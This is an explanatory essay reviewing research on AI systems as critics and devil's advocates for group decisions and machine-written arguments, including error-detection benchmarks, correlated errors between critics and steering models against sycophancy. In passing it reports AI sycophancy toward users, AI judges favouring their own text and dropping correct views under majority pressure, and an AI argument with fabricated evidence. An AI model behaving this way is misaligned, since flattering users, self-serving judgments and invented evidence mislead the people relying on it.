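An AI devil's advocate does not necessarily remove the social risk for a human who actually disagrees. For the group to change its mind, a voting member usually has to say that the AI has a point. A junior who does so is still contradicting three seniors, even if the AI spoke first. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. One junior concluded that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well decide without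 the AI.

An AI critic could help more by asking for information than by taking the dissenter's side. In the garden-center example, it might ask what evidence the company has that plants survive two days in a van. The head of the nursery could then mention the batch that arrived dead. Answering a question is much easier than announcing that the head of marketing's plan won't work. Asking for information would not help a junior who disagrees about priorities, as in the Korean experiment, because no single fact would settle the argument.

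An AI devil's advocate is convenient because it has nothing to lose by objecting, but this may also make its objections less persuasive. Nemeth suggests that courage is part of what makes sincere dissent persuasive.

### Accuracy, comfort and the amount of discussion

It's easy to assume that a better discussion is longer, more pleasant and more likely to reach the right answer. In these experiments the three did not go together:

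| AI system | Accuracy | Members' reactions | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive critic of an AI adviser (Chiang) | Slightly higher | Lower ratings of themselves and teammates | Many more words |
| Summaries, nudges and devil's advocacy (Córdova) | Much higher | Ratings of the group process unchanged | Similar number of messages |
| Facilitation without a critic (Alsobay) | No significant change | No significant change | More facts, similar number of messages |
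| Counterarguments (Lee) | Not measured | Juniors more satisfied, but no safer | No significant change |
| Counterarguments and relayed dissent (Lee) | Not measured | Juniors less safe and less satisfied | Perhaps longer messages from juniors |

A company that chose its AI critic by asking employees which one they liked would probably reject Chiang's most accurate version. It might prefer Lee's counterarguments, although nobody knows whether they improved any decisions. Lee's promotion and contractor tasks had no correct answer, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Their results are useful for deciding how to treat junior employees, but they are not evidence that the system catches mistakes.

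People's opinions of the AI can also differ from their opinions of the meeting. Córdova and colleagues found that participants rated the system more favorably when it addressed the whole group than when it wrote to them privately. Some disliked the idea that it was telling each member something different. But participants rated their group's discussion and their own workload about the same whether the AI was public, private or absent. The public and private versions were also equally accurate, so in this case an organization could choose the one people prefer without giving up accuracy.

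### Whether people discount an AI's objection

Seniors in Lee's study gave the clearest evidence that people sometimes discount an objection because it comes from an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said that its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Timing and consistency also mattered. A senior in the 2025 report found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it as the discussion went on. Others noticed that its position shifted with the group's, which made it seem to disagree automatically rather than hold an opinion of its own.

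People do not always react this way. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) studied AI opposition with 45 design students, who worked alone to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 read instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received four objections from an AI critic, written from the point of view of residents, city staff or other groups. This last group sorted the objections and then received four more.

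The students who faced the AI knew that its objections were synthetic but still took many of them seriously. About half of the labels they attached to the objections were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful." For example, after the AI objected that some older residents might not use computers or smartphones, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to the city's call center. That objection is easy to evaluate no matter who makes it. The students also had no superiors in the room and no group decision to defend, which may explain why they were more receptive than Lee's seniors.

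The written instructions worked almost as well as the AI. Students with the instructions made 1.6 edits on average and those with the AI made 1.9, compared with 0.5 for students who only reviewed their work. The instructions and AI groups reported reconsidering their designs to the same degree. Han and Martelaro write that students with the AI generated and discarded more ideas than those with the instructions, but the difference in new ideas was not significant, and the AI group deleted four ideas compared with three in the instructions group. Nobody judged whether the final designs were better.

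The critic also let students mark parts of their design that it should not challenge further, which could undermine its purpose. Of the 15 students, 11 used this feature to protect existing ideas, including plans to use chatbots and other AI. Some control is sensible because designers cannot argue about everything at once. But if the garden-center chain's head of marketing could exempt the claim that plants survive shipping, the critic would not challenge the one assumption that mattered.

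None of these experiments separates the effect of the AI label from the effect of the assigned role. Chiang's participants knew that the critic, which appeared in the chat as a red skull, was both an AI and a devil's advocate. Córdova instructed the system not to reveal what type of message it was sending, so its objections may have seemed less like a ritual, but no group received the same objections with a devil's advocate label. The relayed messages in Lee's experiment come closest, since they were a junior's sincere opinions sent in the AI's name. But no group saw the same messages in the junior's name, so we can't know whether the seniors would have ignored those too. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing messages attributed to humans with messages attributed to AI.

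Nemeth's second experiment, in which the dissenter's words stayed the same and only the explanation changed, suggests how to do it. Each group would receive the same written objection, but with one of four explanations:

| | Had instructions to oppose the plan | Assessed the plan freely and concluded it was flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | Assigned human dissent | Sincere human dissent |
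| AI system | Assigned AI dissent | Unprompted AI dissent |

As with a human critic, the listener needs to know whether the AI system would also have objected to a sound plan. The experiment would not need to settle the difficult question of whether an AI system can sincerely believe anything.

Half the objections in such an experiment should identify a real flaw and half should be mistaken. If all of them were correct, a group would look wise for believing everything and stubborn for ignoring everything. The researchers should also record whether members checked each objection before accepting or rejecting it. Ignoring an AI's general complaint about risk may save time, but ignoring its specific, correct claim about a carrier's contract without reading the contract is a mistake.

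## Tests of human and AI critics on machine-written arguments

A machine argument is a case that an AI system writes for a conclusion, such as a chatbot's memo recommending that the garden-center chain build its warehouse. Few researchers have tested critics on such arguments. Most studies of AI critics use summaries, computer code, factual answers or scientific papers by human authors, because these can contain mistakes that the researchers know about in advance. In the early work, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had language models criticize summaries to assist human evaluators, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to bugs in code. A critic can often prove that code has a bug by running it, but there is no comparable test for the argument in the warehouse memo.

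The most direct evidence comes from expert ratings of critiques of arguments, including machine-written ones, and from experiments in which people read debates between AI systems or AI advice on logic problems. None of these studies measured how many real flaws a critic finds in machine-written arguments. The best counts are of flaws found in scientific papers written by people, so they are indirect evidence.

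### Critiques of arguments without an agreed answer

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of roughly 440 short arguments about philosophy, politics, AI safety and similar subjects. AI systems wrote about half of the critiques and most of the text in 68 of the arguments. Expert raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central a point it attacked, how well the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct.

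One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought." This objection is plausible but wrong, because reporting what somebody believes is not a moral claim, and three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim, because her beliefs include moral ones. The raters gave that one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9.

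Both critiques name a premise, give a reason and reach the same verdict on the argument. A reader who checks only whether an objection is specific and confident could not tell them apart.

Cooper and colleagues report that the AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak. The sample isn't a fair measure of how AI critics usually perform, because the researchers deliberately included critiques that the best AI judges disagreed about or wrongly rated highly. One person rated nearly every critique, while each of the other raters covered less than a quarter. Raters could also often tell which critiques came from an AI. The main results do not separate the machine-written arguments from the rest.

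### Finding errors planted in research papers

To count the flaws that AI critics miss, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review services. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked whether they had left any out. Unstated assumptions may be hard to find because they, too, are missing from the text. If the warehouse memo never mentions that the carrier must agree to take live plants, the critic has no doubtful sentence to attack.

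In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They spread the errors across several copies of each paper so that no copy contained more than four. Their system, Skepthical, found 71 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81 percent, which was not significantly better than Skepthical's 77 percent.

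The choice of model made the biggest difference, but instructions helped the weaker models. These are the shares of astrophysics errors that three models found when the prompt simply asked for a referee report, and when it gave detailed instructions on what to check:

| Model | Simple request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

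Tests that use planted errors probably overstate how good critics are. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions an AI system had written into papers. The inserted contradictions may be easier to find because they clash with the sentences around them, whereas an author's own mistake often runs consistently through the paper.

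Finding a wrong number is also different from noticing that a conclusion does not follow. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested whether reviews changed when researchers edited a paper to damage its logic, and concluded that automatic reviewers could not assess the consistency of research logic by themselves. Newer models may do better, but *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found a similar weakness in reviews by Gemma, an open model from Google. Human reviewers aimed 45 percent of their criticisms at higher-level matters such as the paper's contribution and limitations, compared with 38 percent for Gemma, which focused more on procedure.

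### False objections and the cost of checking them

A critic can find more flaws by objecting to more things. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. Systems that found more planted errors generally also made more comments.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested for false objections by having the systems review unaltered copies of the papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent, and mathematics was the main source of mistakes. However, the researchers used AI judges and automatic checks to identify false objections, and counted only clear errors. They excluded low-confidence points and matters of interpretation, which make up much of what a critic would raise about a business plan.

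The most thorough human check is by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models, which could also inspect the papers' code and supplementary files. For each paper, the scientists picked the best and worst human reviewer as points of comparison:

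| Reviewer | Criticisms that were wrong or unclear | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18% | 50% |
| Worst human | 21% | 36% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human but chose more important things to criticize. Part of their advantage in importance may come from being limited to five criticisms per paper, since human reviewers averaged about nine and a reviewer's ninth criticism is usually less important than the first. Every paper was also later published in a leading journal, so the study shows little about whether a critic would notice that a paper had flaws that couldn't be fixed.

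At GPT-5.2's rate, a list of five criticisms has about an even chance of including at least one that is wrong or unclear. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the AI models' mistakes to unfamiliarity with the conventions of a specialized field, losing track of material spread over long documents, or exaggerating minor issues. An AI critic of the warehouse memo could easily exaggerate minor issues, since its job is to find something wrong.

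The staff time needed to check an AI critic's objections costs far more than generating them. GPT-5.5's reviews cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper. The scientists in the *Nature* study spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about seven minutes per rating. At that pace, going through GPT-5.5's 51 comments on one psychology paper would take about six hours. A company that budgets only for generating the reviews will either use more staff time than it planned or leave most of the objections unread.

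### Whether readers judge better with a critique

A correct objection helps only if it changes the reader's judgment, and people can notice that a machine's judgment is faulty yet do very little about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts examined an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the wrong ratings and 10 percent of the correct ones. But they changed their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong, and in 17 percent where it was right.

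Readers may also miss the most important flaws. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) asked people to compare a human's argument with an AI system's. Those who thought the AI's text was at least as good didn't notice that its evidence was fabricated. A critic who looked up the sources would have exposed the fabrication, which these readers evidently weren't going to find by reading carefully.

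General skepticism is a poor substitute for a specific objection. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a warning to verify it, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and some received guidance that didn't state the answer directly.

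These measures reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people less willing to use good advice. Only the warning improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice. None of the measures showed people which step of the advice was wrong, as a critic is supposed to.

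People can misjudge a critique. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes valued a chatbot answer's length and apparent effort more than its accuracy. If readers judge critiques the same way, a long, well-organized one might persuade them to reject a sound memo.

A debate between two AI systems is the counterpart of dialectical inquiry, and a one-sided critique is the counterpart of devil's advocacy. In the latest human test of debate, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among people who read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. It went from 51 to 49 percent among people who questioned a single AI advocate, which defended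 the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Because the debate group started about ten points lower, it finished only about nine points ahead, a gap that could easily be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each group. The single advocate recommended an answer and no other AI attacked it, which is closer to the expert approach than to devil's advocacy. The experiment suggests that opposition helps people judge machine arguments, but it doesn't show whether they need a full opposing case or only a critique.

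### When two critics miss the same flaw

Adding a second critic seems an obvious way to catch more flaws. Suppose each critic misses 25 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25). If their errors are identical, both will miss 25 percent, and the second critic adds nothing. For anything in between, the formula is:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

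Here m is the share that each critic misses, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Among ten judges built from small, freely downloadable models, it averaged 0.21. Among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it was 0.56. If critics' errors were correlated to the same degree, the results would be:

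| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both critics miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6% |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 10% |
| 0.56 (leading models from three companies) | 17% |
| 1 (identical) | 25% |

The middle rows are only a rough guide, because picking the better response is a different task from finding a flaw in an argument. But the misses in Litvak's test also suggest shared blind spots. If the eleven systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. They all missed the same seven of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second copy of a critic may add almost nothing.

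It's less clear whether a company can solve the problem by buying its critic from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from changing developers. On one set of questions, the errors of leading models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the type of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of another kind of AI judge.

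A weaker critic can be more useful than a second strong one if it makes different mistakes. The correlation between the mistakes of the leading models and those of the small open ones was only 0.07. If the first critic misses 25 percent of flaws and a weaker one misses 40 percent, then at that correlation both would miss about 11 percent, compared with 17 percent for two strong critics that make similar mistakes. However, the weaker critic may raise more false objections that someone has to check.

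AI critics also tend to make the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21 percent of pairs from AI reviewers, but in only 3 percent of pairs from human reviewers. The human reviewers listed more criticisms, which leaves more pairs that cannot match, so these numbers exaggerate the difference. But *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found the same pattern in reviews of cancer research, where the models named similar limitations and the experts named different, complementary ones.

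### Critics that give way or favor their own work

Critics who start with different views may not keep them after a discussion. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. In their instructions, some judges were given a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 percent of the time and judges in the majority 8 percent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54 percent of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

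Without a consensus requirement, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were right (26 percent of the time) than when they were wrong (18 percent). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong.

Collecting opinions separately avoided the pressure to agree. Three copies of the same model reached 54 percent accuracy by voting without discussion, ten percentage points higher than under forced consensus. Similarly, human judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate with others than they had been after reading it. A company using several AI critics to review a memo therefore has some reason to collect their objections separately before sharing them among the critics.

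Another problem arises when the same model writes and critiques an argument. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which AI judges preferred their own text. A model that reviews its own argument may therefore notice a flaw but treat it as minor. Using a different model as the critic should reduce this bias, although both models could still miss the same flaws.

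### Steering a model toward devil's advocacy

AI critics also have to be able to disagree with their users. Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. A manager who tells a chatbot that she likes the warehouse plan and then asks for criticism may get praise with a few small suggestions.

The usual remedy is to instruct the model to play devil's advocate. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, instead changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Other researchers had measured how these numbers differ when a model plays a particular role instead of its usual one. Kelkar and colleagues added the difference for the devil's advocate role to the activations in one of the model's middle layers:

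new activations = ordinary activations + strength × devil's advocate difference

In one test, two models chose between two answers to philosophical questions after the user stated an opinion. Steering toward the devil's advocate reduced how often Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer by 9 percentage points, from 60 percent, and how often Qwen 3 32B did so by 17 points, from 84 percent. A method designed to reduce sycophancy lowered the rates by 9 and 21 points, respectively. Part of the effect on Qwen may have come from disturbing the model, because adding random numbers of the same overall size also weakened its preference for the user's answer.

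The model could over-correct and start rejecting true statements as well. The researchers tested this by giving Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. The devil's advocate version gave the correct fact in 13 of the 16 cases, and the other three were unresolved. The ordinary model was correct in all 16, as were versions steered toward the roles of a skeptic and a judge.

This is a reason to prefer the skeptic or the judge, but it does not show that the devil's advocate over-corrected. An AI system graded the answers from saved excerpts, most of which were cut off at 500 characters, so some of the unresolved answers may have been correct. The test was also so small that even a perfect score on 16 claims is compatible with a true error rate of about 17 percent.

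A role's name does not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward a "contrarian" role made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when the researchers steered it away from that role. None of the questions required a model to find a flaw in an argument, and a model that disagrees more often is not necessarily better at knowing when to disagree.

### What might carry over from human groups

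Experiments with human groups suggest several conditions that could make criticism more useful. Researchers have tested some of these conditions with AI systems, but rarely on machine-written arguments.

The most encouraging evidence is for giving critics independent information. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Skepthical had to retrieve the cited papers and check the citations against them. It found 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature. Letting Claude run code also raised the share of numerical errors it found in astrophysics from 79 to 91 percent.

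*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports a related result for critiques of planned behavioral experiments. An AI critic wrote better critiques than human critics when it first simulated the experiment, but not when it had no simulation. The comparison covered only 14 questions, and the system's developers rated the critiques. Still, all of these results suggest that it helps to give a critic something to look up or test along with the argument. In the garden-center case, that might be the chain's shipping records, where a critic could find the batch of plants that arrived dead.

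Readers learn more from an objection when the critic was free to agree than when the critic had to object. METR's reviewers had this freedom when they accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasoning. An AI critic would have it if its instructions allowed it to report no serious flaw. Reviews of unaltered papers measure how often a critic invents problems, but they do not compare critics who may agree with critics who must object. Researchers could easily run that comparison on a set of machine-written arguments, half of them sound and half flawed.

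Carro and colleagues' panels provide a partial test of persistence on machine arguments. The judges discussed debates between AI systems, and those in the minority often dropped a correct view under pressure from the majority. Telling critics to hold their position would presumably prevent some of this, but it would also make them defend false objections for longer. A better rule, which the panels did not test, might be to withdraw an objection only in response to new evidence or a specific reason, and not because others disagree.

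The author of an argument could also have a duty to answer critics, as the supporters of a proposed saint once had. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) describes a way to measure whether machine arguers do this. One AI system proposes a scientific hypothesis, another challenges it, and an AI judge labels each challenge as answered, conceded, partly answered or dropped. If a critic asked the author of the warehouse memo for evidence that plants survive two days in a van, a reply that described the packaging but gave no survival figures would be only a partial answer.

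These labels record whether a reply deals with the challenge, but a reply can do that and still be wrong. This matters for AI authors, which can easily produce a fluent answer to every objection. An AI author that had to reply might just add another page of plausible text. The labels alone cannot show whether requiring replies leads to better decisions.

The last condition is that the decision-maker must answer the objections. This might be necessary because the experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the AI's ratings but left their own unchanged. Requiring a written reason for overruling each serious objection would at least make such cases visible. Some evidence supports a similar rule when the decision-maker is an AI system. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to choose among other models' answers by comparing the evidence for each and explaining why it rejected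 the alternatives. The model was more accurate than simple voting, but the tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers. They also don't show how much the explanations contributed, because training also rewarded the model for correct answers.

People may find a critic more useful after they have written down their own reasons. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI assistants on 21 people who were choosing investments. One assistant recommended funds. The other commented on the reasons participants had written for their own choices, and its comments led to slightly better outcomes and fitted more naturally into their thinking. The recommendations took less work to use and offered more new ideas, and participants split evenly over which assistant they preferred. The study tested AI criticism of human reasoning, however, and a manager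 who approves a machine-written memo may have no reasons of her own for a critic to examine.

### An assigned human, an AI system or someone who disagrees

Someone who wants a machine argument challenged can assign a person, assign an AI system or look for a person who already disagrees. There seems to be no experiment that compares all three on the same machine arguments, so the following comparison combines results from different tasks:

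| | Assigned human | Assigned AI system | Human who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Depends on who gets the job | Broad, but without local facts unless someone supplies them | Often connected to the reason for disagreeing |
| Independence | Probably different blind spots from the AI author's | May share the AI author's mistakes | Has already reached a different conclusion |
| Cost | Staff time to write and check objections | Very little to write objections, but staff time to check them | Staff time, and may be impossible to find |
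| Credibility | Listeners may discount the role | Listeners may ignore it or trust it too much | Usually highest, but lower for junior staff |

Whether a person or an AI system has the more useful expertise depends on what kind of flaw is likely. AI critics are good at checking calculations and comparing parts of a long text, and in Kim and colleagues' study GPT-5.2 made more useful criticisms than the best human reviewer. But the models often misunderstood the conventions of specialized fields. They can also lack local knowledge. Only the nursery head knows about the dead plants, though her critique of the warehouse memo would probably be less polished than GPT-5.2's.

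One AI reviewer and one human reviewer make a good pair for getting independent criticism. In the same study, a single AI reviewer raised 27 percent of the points that a given human reviewer made, about the same as the 26 percent that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human criticism, and most of these were correct. Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would lose much more than replacing one. Three AI reviewers together discussed the parts of the paper that drew 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 percent.

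These figures assume that the human reviewers did their own work. An employee assigned to criticize a machine-written memo may ask a chatbot for objections and lightly edit them. The company would then be paying for a human review that misses the same flaws an AI system would miss.

Using an AI critic instead of a human one saves less than it appears to, because people have to check the AI's objections. It saves the most when a reader can verify the objections quickly, for example by opening a cited contract. An objection about how customers will behave may take longer to check than to write.

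Credibility is the hardest quality to compare between human and AI critics. Some senior group members in Lee's Korean experiment ignored an AI critic because it was an AI, while other readers have trusted chatbots because they wrote at length. Someone who sincerely disagrees should be more persuasive than an assigned critic, whether human or AI, at least among equals. But the experiments that support this only tested arguments between people, and nobody knows whether readers take sincere dissent as seriously when it contradicts a machine they consider more knowledgeable than the dissenting colleague.

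Sincere disagreement may also become rarer if an organization circulates an AI's critique before asking people for their views, because reading the same text first could pull them toward one opinion.
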